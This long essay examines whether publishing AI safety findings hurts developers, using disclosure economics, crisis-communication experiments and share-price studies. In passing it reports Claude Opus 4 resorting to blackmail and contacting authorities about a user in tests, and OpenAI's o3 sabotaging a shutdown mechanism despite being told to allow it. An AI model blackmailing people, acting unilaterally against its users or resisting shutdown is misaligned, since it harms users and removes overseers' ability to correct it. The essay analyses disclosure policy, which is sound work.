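# Whether publishing safety research harms an AI company politically and competitively

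## What AI labs publish about failures, and who might hold it against them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models before release and publish some of what they find, including unflattering results. A developer may report that its own model deceived testers, tried to avoid shutdown or helped an attacker. Researchers call such behaviours failure modes, and several developers employ staff to provoke and document them. People disagree about how publishing these findings affects the company. Some think it loses standing with governments and customers while rivals that published nothing keep theirs. Others think it earns trust, or at least loses less than it would by keeping quiet.

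Most of the debate concerns Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, which publishes a great deal about its models' faults and has also been in open conflict with the US government. In October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the form in which a company about to sell shares must tell investors about its risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one of the form's warnings: Anthropic's "public positions on AI regulation and safety could subject us to heightened scrutiny". This warning is about the company's positions and does not mention test results. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the two.

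### The documents

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and faults. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ran to 120 pages and included a test in which the model resorted to blackmail. System cards began as voluntary disclosure, meaning that no law required them, so companies could release a model without one. Goldman notes that OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 a month before Opus 4 came out, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

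Research papers usually examine one failure mode in depth, with enough detail about the experiment for others to repeat it. Publishing them is entirely voluntary. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability out of 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. This work is also the most likely to find misbehavior in a company's own models.

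A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. In an older summary, Anthropic describes setting capability thresholds, for instance for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and tying them to levels of security and deployment measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, also covers regular risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and outside review. These frameworks started as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

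Incident reports describe failures that happened outside staged tests. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. These reports go to the authorities, and publishing an account of the same incident is mostly optional.

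Disclosure is now only partly voluntary. California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they still largely decide how hard to look for deception in their own models and how vividly to describe what they find. The debate over whether publishing harms a company is about those decisions.

### The people who might react

Officials have the most ways to hurt a company. Stanciuc, citing Politico and Axios, reports that Anthropic's list of these ways includes investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Customers can delay purchases, buy elsewhere or bargain harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic expects some customers may do so over its dispute with the Pentagon. Buyers worried by a test result could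 do the same.

Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A plaintiff would want to cite a system card in which the company had described the fault that caused the harm, though the defence might cite the same page as proof that the company had warned its users.

Journalists largely decide which of the 120 pages the public hears about. Rivals can benefit from the contrast without saying anything. Charnock and colleagues also describe a tactic in which a developer points to a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own need no improvement. Recruits matter because people who study failure modes are scarce and many of them want to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that draws on conversations with current and former lab staff, quotes a lead researcher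 at Anthropic who calls colleagues there "generally very free to publish things", though the essay adds that they weigh the effort it takes. That freedom would be a reason for some candidates to join.

### How the argument runs

The argument that publishing safety research harms a lab depends on a series of steps, and it fails if any of them does not happen. A lab looks for faults in its model, finds some and publishes them. Officials, customers and journalists assume that the faults belong to that lab's model alone, rather than to AI models in general. Rivals that did not look for faults, or did not publish them, now seem safer, although nobody has learned anything about their models. The lab and everyone watching it conclude that it is sensible to publish less or to look for faults less.

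After the headlines about Claude Opus 4, a commenter on an AI safety forum lamented that Anthropic was "being punished for being the only organization openly publishing such research". Another commenter disagreed. In some tests the model had contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing, and this commenter thought Anthropic was presenting this as a desired feature, for which people could fairly blame the company. The system card had listed the behaviour among "concerning extremes", but the reply suggests that some people may have been angry about what they thought was a design decision.

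Goldman records that some people on social media thought the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic, which is consistent with the later links in the chain. But within days Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to turn it off, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Resistance to shutdown was evidently not unique to Claude. Anthropic has also warned that a significant incident at any frontier developer could do "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If test results spread blame in the same way, a rival gains little by staying silent. It isn't obvious that they do, because tests, unlike accidents, have no victims.

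Goldman thought Anthropic's frankness would probably make other companies less forthcoming. In the essay on closed-door research, a former OpenAI policy researcher found it "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution attached. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most such research does get published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. The essay also cites a Financial Times report in which former Google DeepMind researchers described new caution about papers that might make the company's Gemini models look worse than their rivals.

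The essay acknowledges that this evidence is thin and that lack of time probably explains most unpublished safety work. It also suggests that a lab may keep a safety technique to itself for commercial reasons unrelated to embarrassment, because corporate customers pay for reliability and the technique gives the lab an advantage. A rival's silence therefore does not show that the rival fears punishment.

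Investigating problems less is worse than publishing less about them, because then even the company does not know what is wrong. Charnock and colleagues raise the risk that pressure to disclose may discourage developers from looking too closely at how they govern their internal use of AI. A legal duty to publish all findings could make this worse, because the only sure way for a company to avoid publishing a problem would be not to find it.

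### Two replies

Those who favour publication argue that it earns trust. Anthropic claims in its policy priorities that telling the public about model risks "improves public trust", and it wants the law to require companies to publish catastrophic risk evaluations and summaries of safety tests. Such a law would prevent rivals from profiting by staying silent. Anthropic has an interest in this law, because a company that already publishes has the least to lose from it, and it offers no measurement to support its claim about trust. Charnock and colleagues explain how publication could earn trust. Each disclosure leaves a record against which outsiders can check what the company later says and does, and a company with such a record has a better claim to be believed than one without.

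Businesses seem most likely to reward a vendor for being candid about faults that would harm them directly. A business that lets a model work in its systems has good reason to want to know whether the model might lock people out of them. But catastrophic risk falls on everybody, whichever vendor the business picks, so the business has little selfish reason to reward candor about it.

The other reply is that concealed problems come out anyway and do more harm than if the company had disclosed them. Goldman argues that hiding problems found before release will "breed mistrust, slow adoption" and get in the way of fixing them. The Palisade result is a fair example of how such problems come out, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. Charnock and colleagues add that a company that identifies a worrying practice early can deal with it before it leads to an incident or an enforcement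 action.

The strength of this argument about exposure depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a failure. They are likely to find failures in a model on public sale, but much less likely to find them in a model that a company uses only internally. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access can hardly confirm what a developer reports about an internal model. A cynical executive could therefore accept the argument and still keep quiet about internal systems.

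### What exactly draws the punishment

A disclosure penalty is a loss that falls on a company because it published something, and that silence would have spared it. Both halves of the definition matter. A company can publish a fault and later suffer for something else entirely, or suffer for a fault that outsiders would have found within the month. At least five different things can bring trouble on an AI developer, and people often call all of them punishment for safety research:

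1. A published finding. People read about the blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 system card and trusted Anthropic less.
2. A public opinion on policy. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation so that it serves the regulated firm and burdens its competitors.
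3. A usage restriction, that is, a contract term that forbids certain uses of a model. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
4. A dangerous capability. In June 2026 the government issued an export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst who spoke to Fortune (2026), thought investors should have expected something of the sort from a company that builds things powerful enough to scare people.
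5. A real incident. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, and nobody needed a system card to find out.

Strictly speaking, only a published finding can produce a disclosure penalty. A company that had never released a test result would have had much the same trouble if it had lobbied for regulation, refused the Pentagon's terms or built a model that alarmed the Commerce Department. Linthicum also thought the government's behaviour that June had a "chilling effect" on research. If he is right, developers may grow more cautious for reasons unrelated to what anyone published about failures.

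The categories do overlap. Anthropic disclosed a large jump in the cyber abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it, as Charnock and colleagues note, so an official might first learn of a dangerous capability from the developer's own disclosure. Staying silent would have delayed that discovery, but probably not for long once customers had the model. The S-1 also contains a borderline case. Anthropic warns that the mere perception of manipulative behaviour in its models could bring regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, whether or not anyone is harmed, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. That perception could come from Anthropic's own tests or from someone else's.

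Timing helps to tell the cases apart. Sacks made his accusation nearly five months after the Claude Opus 4 card appeared, in direct reply to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and his complaint was about state regulation. This suggests that he objected to an opinion rather than the card. Stated reasons also help, but only to a degree, because an official who is angry about a contract may well quote the company's own system card simply because it is convenient.

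The best evidence of whether publishing harms a lab, when it is available, is how customers and officials treat the lab's rivals. Suppose two labs' models show the same fault and only one lab has published it. If customers and officials know about both faults but turn against only the lab that published, then publishing harmed it, whereas if they turn against both labs, the fault itself did the harm. A lab that never ran the test has no result to compare, so this comparison depends on outsiders who run the same test on every lab's models.

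## What the economics of disclosure predicts

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller will admit to a fault that buyers cannot see. Their models show what an audience must believe, or not know, for the seller to benefit from staying silent, though they cannot settle whether publishing harms an AI company. The starting point is the surprising result that, under fairly simple conditions, a seller never benefits from staying silent.

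### Why silence should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the result with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. He is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers pay the lowest price consistent with his statement, so he does best to give the exact number.

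The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose each lab's model has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it behaves, every score is equally likely, and each lab knows its own. The public values a lab at its published score and values a silent lab at the average score of all the silent labs. If every lab is silent, that average is 0.5, so labs above 0.5 do better by publishing. Once they have published, the silent labs average 0.25, and those above 0.25 publish too. The average then falls to 0.125, and this continues until every lab with a score above zero has a reason to publish.

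Economists call this unravelling. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University notes, that the process cannot stop partway. The best of the silent labs always scores above their average, so it always gains by publishing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

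If these conditions held for AI, labs would not be penalised for disclosure. The public would rate a lab that published a score of 0.30 at 0.30, and would have rated it at zero if it had stayed silent. This is the most rigorous version of the argument that concealment harms a company more than candour, and it doesn't depend on goodwill or reputation. Grossman deliberately assumed that the seller had no competitors and would never deal with the buyer again, which gives the seller the strongest motive to hide things.

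But this prediction rests on demanding assumptions: sellers cannot lie, buyers can check claims for free, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI lab can verify that statement when the lab makes it.

He also found that when a buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. By this logic, a developer would put its best results at the front of a long system card, but journalists may start reading elsewhere.

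### When publishing costs something

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith sets out in the lecture notes, adds a fixed cost of publishing. A lab now publishes only if its score minus the cost is at least the value of silence. If the cost is c and the lowest score that a lab will publish is T, then T − c must equal the average of all scores below T. With every score between 0 and 1 equally likely, that average is T/2, so T = 2c.

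Labs scoring below 0.2 stay silent when the cost of publishing is 0.1, and labs scoring below 0.4 stay silent when it is 0.2. The threshold rises twice as fast as the cost because each lab that falls silent has a higher score than those already silent, which improves the reputation of silent labs and makes silence more attractive to the next lab up. A lab scoring 0.30 stops publishing once the cost exceeds 0.15, and no lab publishes at a cost of 0.5 or more.

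According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), economists usually take the cost of disclosure to mean the expense of making a claim verifiable and harmful reactions from regulators, consumers or competitors. For an AI lab, it would include staff time, lawsuits that quote the system card, and hostility from officials.

Smith points out that in these models, firms that don't yet know their results would prefer to commit to never disclosing them. Publishing cannot raise the average value of all firms, because the public is right on average whether or not anyone discloses. It only shifts value from weaker firms to stronger ones, and the cost of publishing is a pure loss. The belief that disclosure earns trust for the whole industry therefore depends on something these models leave out, such as customers who would not buy AI at all without disclosure.

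A clear result is harder to withhold than a doubtful one. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later paper by Verrecchia in which more precise information lowers the threshold for publishing, because withholding it does the firm more damage. A lab can therefore keep quiet more easily about odd behaviour in a contrived scenario than about a plain failure on a standard test. Zhu's slides on the original model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggest that the cost of disclosure may fall as information ages, which would explain why companies release some news late. An AI developer might likewise describe a fault only after replacing the model.

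A cost of disclosure does not always stop unravelling, and Bertomeu and colleagues call it a common mistake to think that any cost is enough. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, outsiders will think so poorly of silent firms that a firm will accept a moderate cost to disclose. A silent lab would face this pressure if people seriously suspected that it might be hiding something catastrophic, but not if they suspected only an occasional rude answer.

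### When nobody knows whether the lab looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. He answered that a silent manager may have no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea, arguing that managers can withhold bad news because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or none.

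To see how this works for AI, keep the scores between 0 and 1, let publishing be free, and suppose that each lab has tested its model with probability p. An untested lab cannot prove that it never ran the test. Call the value of a silent lab x. A lab that has tested will publish only a score above x, so the silent labs are a mixture. A share 1 − p of all labs never tested, and their models average 1/2. A share p·x tested and got a score below x, and their models average x/2. The public values a silent lab at the average of this mixture:

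x = [(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

The solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). Whether a lab that has tested and found 0.30 publishes that result depends on p.

| Chance that a lab has tested | Value of a silent lab | Share of silent labs that are hiding a result | Gain or loss from publishing 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 55% | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% | +0.06 |
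| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% | +0.21 |

At p = 0.5, the lab suffers a true disclosure penalty. It falls to 0.30 after publishing a mediocre result, while a rival with the same fault stays silent and keeps 0.41. At p = 0.9, the same lab gains by publishing the same result. Publishing becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.82. The only difference between these cases is how likely the public thinks it is that a lab has tested its model.

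The public also undervalues labs that never tested. It should value them at 0.5 but values them at 0.41 or 0.24, because it suspects them of hiding something.

Adding a publishing cost makes the lab prefer silence again. If p is 0.9 and the cost is 0.1, silence is worth about 0.25, while publishing a result worth 0.30 brings only 0.20 after the cost, so the lab keeps quiet. When a lab faces both problems, neither has to be large to stop it from publishing.

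Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure probably explains a company's silence when the company obviously has the information, while Dye's model may fit better when outsiders can't tell whether it does. If an AI developer's safety framework promises tests for help with biological weapons, outsiders can assume it has run them unless it broke that promise. But they can't tell whether it also tested how its model behaves in a fictional office when given a motive for blackmail. They should therefore expect labs to disclose less about deception than about weapons, even if labs find both equally embarrassing.

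A lab that publishes anything on deception also changes p for its rivals. Once people know that tests for deception exist and that a competitor runs them, they have more reason to ask why another lab reports no results. If so, the first lab to publish suffers the largest penalty and makes it harder for the others to stay silent.

Test results can be inconclusive as well as good or bad. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who finds low quality can stay silent and look the same as a seller whose tests were inconclusive. Tests for deception make this easy, since researchers often disagree about what a model was doing. A company can also publish a good deal and still hide its worst results. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), an investor with poor early returns can leave them out by presenting a shorter trading record, because nobody knows how long the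 record really is. Similarly, a system card that reports thirty tests doesn't show whether the lab ran thirty or fifty.

All these models assume that the audience knows what to be suspicious about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, studied a market in which some consumers have never thought of a possible side effect. The more such consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose it. People who have never imagined a chatbot resisting shutdown will not hold it against a company that it says nothing on the subject, and they may first learn of the idea from a system card. This seems to me the largest gap between the theory and the AI market, because unravelling depends entirely on suspicious buyers.

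### Why a lab might choose not to look

The analysis so far assumes that each lab either has a result or does not. In practice a lab decides whether to test, and, paradoxically, requiring it to publish the results can discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the law makes labs publish every result but does not make them test. A silent lab must then be one that has not tested, so the public values it at the average, 0.5. A lab that tests must publish whatever it finds, which is also worth 0.5 on average. Since a lab can expect to gain nothing by testing, even a small expense is enough to deter it.

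Suppose that publication is optional and p is 0.5. A lab that has not tested gets 0.41. A lab that tests gets 0.59 on average, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it would pay up to 0.17 for the test. As more labs test, the public grows more suspicious of silence and the advantage of testing rises, reaching 0.29 when p is 0.9. If tests are cheap, all labs end up testing, and unravelling then makes them publish.

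*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reaches a less extreme version of this result. In its model, a firm that must publish its test results still gains from testing, because it can set its price to suit the risk it finds. But it gains less than it would if it could withhold the results, so it tests less. Either rule could be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know but weakens firms' incentive to learn about risks.

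An AI developer also has reason to test because it can fix what it finds. This weakens the paradox for faults that would drive customers away, such as a coding assistant deleting files, but less so for faults that would mostly harm people other than customers.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that society should require sellers to disclose. He distinguishes information that raises the value of a thing from foreknowledge that only helps someone get a better price. Finding a fault in an AI model in time to repair it raises the model's value, so his concern about overspending has less force for safety testing.

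Shavell's case for compulsory disclosure also weakens if sellers already know something about their product before they investigate it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that in that case a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome, and a voluntary rule is sometimes better. AI developers are in this position because they have watched the model throughout its training and may have a fair idea which tests it would fail.

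A seller can escape liability for hiding information either by disclosing it or by never acquiring it, as Dye notes in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) find that stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search less for information. A law requiring AI labs to publish results would avoid this problem only if it also required them to run particular tests.

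Even a lab that tests its models can choose a test that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) predict in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model is below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result. A transcript of the model planning blackmail is much more informative, but under this theory a lab has little reason to publish it.

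### Two labs and one finding

The models above mostly treat a finding as information about one company. But a rival can also use it to look for the same fault in its own systems and repair it, which gives the company a different reason to stay silent. As an illustration, suppose there are two labs. Each gains 2 from every published finding, and the publisher also loses 3. The table shows one lab's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

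| | Rival stays silent | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stays silent | 0 | 2 |
| Lab publishes | −1 | 1 |

Publishing leaves the lab worse off by 1 whatever its rival does, because it loses 3 and gains 2. Both labs therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both published. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither lab is hiding anything shameful.

If publishing also gives the publisher a private gain in credibility worth g, it changes the publisher's payoff by g − 1. When g is above 1, each lab publishes regardless of what the other does. In this game, the dispute over whether candour earns trust is about the size of g. Anthropic's claim that disclosure improves public trust would not by itself show that g is above 1, because trust in the whole industry benefits silent rivals equally. For the publisher to gain privately, customers or officials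 have to trust it more than they trust its rivals.

If credibility is purely relative, so that the publisher takes g from its silent rival, the threshold is still 1. But if both labs publish, their gains cancel out and each is left with 1, so publishing may stop setting a lab apart once other labs do it too.

Labs also face this choice again with each new AI model, so each could publish for as long as the other does. A lab that breaks this arrangement gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in that round, then nothing afterwards if its rival also stops publishing. A lab does at least as well by continuing to publish if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But breaches are hard to detect, because a rival that reports no finding may have withheld one or may have found nothing. The same uncertainty protects silent firms in Dye's model.

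### Where the models fit AI labs badly

The audience in these models wants only to judge quality correctly, but some of the people who judge AI labs have other aims. An official who dislikes a company's views on regulation may use an unflattering test result against it and ignore the same result from a company he likes. The harm from publishing then depends on who is in office and what else the company has said, and little on the finding.

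Bertomeu and colleagues' model can account for part of this, because the cost of disclosure varies between firms and outsiders can't observe it. A firm with good results but a high cost may stay silent, so silence is weaker evidence of bad results. The cost can also be negative, which means the firm benefits from disclosing. If silence is worth 0.41, a lab with a score of 0.30 will publish when the benefit is above 0.11. They tested the model on managers' earnings forecasts and found a good deal of bad news, which a single fixed cost cannot explain. Smith suggests that managers might volunteer bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming, because they fear lawsuits over late news, or because the news affects how competitors behave.

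Officials also often choose between a few options, such as whether or not to buy a model. This matters because, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains, unravelling requires an audience that responds to every small improvement in what a lab discloses. If an agency will buy any model that seems good enough, a lab safely above that threshold gains nothing by adding detail, and a lab just below it may be able to pass for a better one by withholding information.

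Faults that several firms share cause a different problem. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm has its own product so that one firm's findings do not affect another's, and they call the alternative a distraction. Shared faults are central for AI, however, because when one company publishes a fault, a rival with the same fault benefits from staying silent only while the public thinks the fault is the publisher's alone.

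Finally, a finding can be bad news about safety and good news about ability, as when a model can plan a convincing deception or break into a network. Milgrom's method requires everybody to rank news in the same order, from less to more favourable, but an investor and a security official may rank such findings in opposite orders. Smith describes related work by Wagenhofer (1990) on a firm whose good news makes another party more likely to act against it. In some cases such a firm discloses only moderate results. An AI lab that wanted to impress customers without alarming the government might do the same.

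### Predictions that evidence could check

If unravelling works, buyers who know that a company has information should mark the company down for withholding it. Experiments can test this directly because the experimenter controls what each side knows. If buyers in an experiment still don't mark companies down enough for silence, AI companies can benefit from silence where Grossman and Milgrom would expect it to fail.

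Verrecchia's and Dye's theories both imply that silent companies have worse products on average. Outsiders could check whether this is true of AI labs by running the same test on every lab's models. If the silent labs' models were no worse, something other than bad results, such as fear of political harm, would have to explain the silence.

Dye's model also implies that mediocre results should appear more often once people expect every lab to test for a fault, and less often if publishing becomes more harmful to the lab. After a company visibly suffers for publishing a finding, labs with similar findings should publish fewer of them or publish them later. Labs that keep publishing as before either don't believe that the finding caused the harm or gain enough credibility to make up for it.

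How the public reacts to a company's rivals would show how it understands a shared fault. Customers who see the fault as a problem with AI in general should lose confidence in several companies at once, while those who see it as one company's problem should move to its competitors.

When the law requires AI companies to disclose test results but lets them decide which tests to run, the economics of disclosure predicts that they will run fewer of the tests they expect to fail, or replace detailed tests with pass/fail ones. This is the hardest prediction to check, because there is no record of the tests a company chose not to run.

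## Evidence from outside AI: experiments, share prices and Meta's internal research

If buyers reason as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, and the other had to guess it. Players who saw the number revealed it when it was favourable and tended to withhold it otherwise, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public gets little such feedback about AI, because it rarely learns what a silent developer knew.

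Nobody could leak the number in that game, but a journalist, a former employee or a court could publish a company's embarrassing finding. Most of the evidence from outside AI is about companies that face this risk.

### Who breaks the news

Researchers who study corporate crises say that an organisation "steals thunder" when it announces its own bad news before anyone else does. In a typical experiment, people read about a fault at an invented company and then rate the company. Some learn of the fault from the company and others from an outsider. The fault is the same in both versions, so any difference in the ratings comes from who broke the news.

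*Softening the blow* (2014) found that owning up considerably reduced the damage to companies with a poor reputation, because people then thought them more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who broke the news.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* found instead that companies with a good reputation benefited. The experiment divided 273 Dutch participants among eight scenarios, which varied the source of the news, the company's reputation and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or a moral offence.

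Chance could explain much of this disagreement. Testing whether owning up helps one kind of company more than the other means comparing four groups of about 68 people each. The standard error of that comparison is √(4/68), or about 0.24 standard deviations of the ratings, so the benefit would have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation for a study of this size to distinguish the difference from chance. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how the public would treat Anthropic, which some people regard as unusually careful and others as manipulative.

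Perceived motive seems to matter too. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. People who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a lab publishes alarming results to win regulation already see a motive, so the lab is likely to get little credit from them for its candour.

Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink suggest in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* that the effect probably also depends on the type of crisis. An AI model's attempt at blackmail in a test is hard to classify because it is a product fault that looks like a moral offence. Readers may blame the company for the model's apparent character as well as for its engineering. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises from Western and non-Western countries and concluded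 that self-disclosure may not work equally well everywhere. AI developers usually publish one system card for the whole world, so the same disclosure may work better in some countries than in others.

These experiments don't measure the legal risk of disclosure, because participants rate an invented company, which they can't sue. *How to tell the crisis* describes a familiar tension in companies between communications staff, who urge quick and full disclosure, and lawyers, who worry about how others will use a spokesperson's words.

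The larger problem is that the experiments compare a company that discloses a fault with one that is exposed, and leave out the company whose fault stays secret. Suppose a company loses d if it publishes a fault and e if an outsider exposes it, and the chance of exposure is q. The expected loss from silence is then q × e, so publishing leads to a smaller loss only when q is greater than d/e. If disclosure reduces the damage from 10 to 6, the company should publish only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 60%. Stealing-thunder experiments help to estimate d/e but not q, which for an AI lab depends largely on whether outsiders can use the model.

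### Admitting a blemish, admitting to AI

Admitting a flaw can make people like a product more. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) tested the effect of adding a little negative information to otherwise favourable product descriptions. People responded better to the product when a flaw was mentioned, provided they were not thinking hard and the flaw came after the good points.

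An AI developer might get this benefit from admitting that its model is sometimes long-winded. It is unlikely to get it from publishing a blackmail test, because the result is more than a small blemish and most people learn of it from a news headline, before they hear any of the model's good points. Corporate buyers and government agencies are also expected to think hard about what they buy.

The thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) are less encouraging, and they do include people who kept quiet. Professors, analysts, supervisors, investment funds and others either disclosed that they had used AI in their work or did not mention it. Audiences consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but they lost even more trust in people exposed by someone else. In the terms used above, d is above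 zero and e is larger than d, so people keep the most trust if they stay quiet and are not exposed.

This is a real disclosure penalty, but it only partly applies to AI labs. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that work done with AI is less legitimate. Students may think a professor who admits to grading with AI is cheating, whereas a lab that publishes a failure mode is reporting the result of a test that most people would want it to run. The public might still dislike the result, but it has less reason to think the lab broke a rule.

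The people under pressure may also disclose vaguely. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, cites Schilke and Reimann in arguing that scholars will underreport their AI use most in the work that matters most. Loi reasons that a disclosure stays attached to a paper permanently and brings stigma at once, before anyone knows whether the paper will be important. Loi describes this as an a priori claim rather than an empirical one. Scholars can underreport without lying, for instance by writing that they consulted AI tools during drafting. The equivalent for a lab would be a system card that mentions "additional alignment evaluations" without describing them.

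An experiment that applied directly to AI labs would need at least three groups. One would read a developer's own account of a failure mode, another would read the same finding from an outside tester, and the third would read nothing about it. Each group would then rate the developer and a rival it had read nothing about. The rival's ratings would show whether only the developer had lost trust.

### What share prices measure

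Participants in experiments have nothing at stake, whereas investors do. An event study uses share prices to estimate what a piece of news cost a company. The researcher first works out how the company's shares normally move with the market, using data from before the news, and then calculates how much the return on the day of the news differed from what the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

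Here α is the shares' usual drift and β is their usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 0.5% on the day a company announces a flaw. The expected return is −0.6%. If the shares fall by 1.2%, the abnormal return is the remaining −0.6%.

A single abnormal return of this size means little, because share prices move for many reasons. If the company's abnormal return typically varies by 2% from day to day, a drop of 0.6% is well within the ordinary range. But the average over 100 independent announcements has a standard error of only 0.2%, so an average drop of 0.6% would be hard to attribute to chance.

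Telang and Wattal (2007) applied this method to software in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its share value on average when someone reported a vulnerability in its product. The loss was larger for severe flaws, small vendors, vendors in competitive markets, and vendors that had no patch ready. Telang and Wattal had reason to expect no effect, since software companies faced little legal liability for security flaws and their customers found it costly to switch.

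I think the finding about patches is the most useful for AI developers. It implies that investors punish an unsolved problem more than a solved one, which fits the former OpenAI researcher's experience that a problem without a solution is much harder to publish. Many failure modes in AI have no equivalent of a patch. A developer can train a model to deceive less often but usually can't show that the fault is gone.

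Vendors' own announcements of security flaws seem to do little damage to their share prices. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) describes a study of Microsoft's regular patch days by Anthony Bettini of the security firm McAfee. Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on those days, but the movements were minor and brief, and Bettini attributed much of the effect to press coverage. Microsoft also supplied the fix, and it released patches on a schedule, so investors expected some bad news and only the unexpected part should have moved the price. The small movements therefore don't show that markets forgive a company that reports its own flaws. A developer that publishes a system card with every model may benefit from routine in a similar way.

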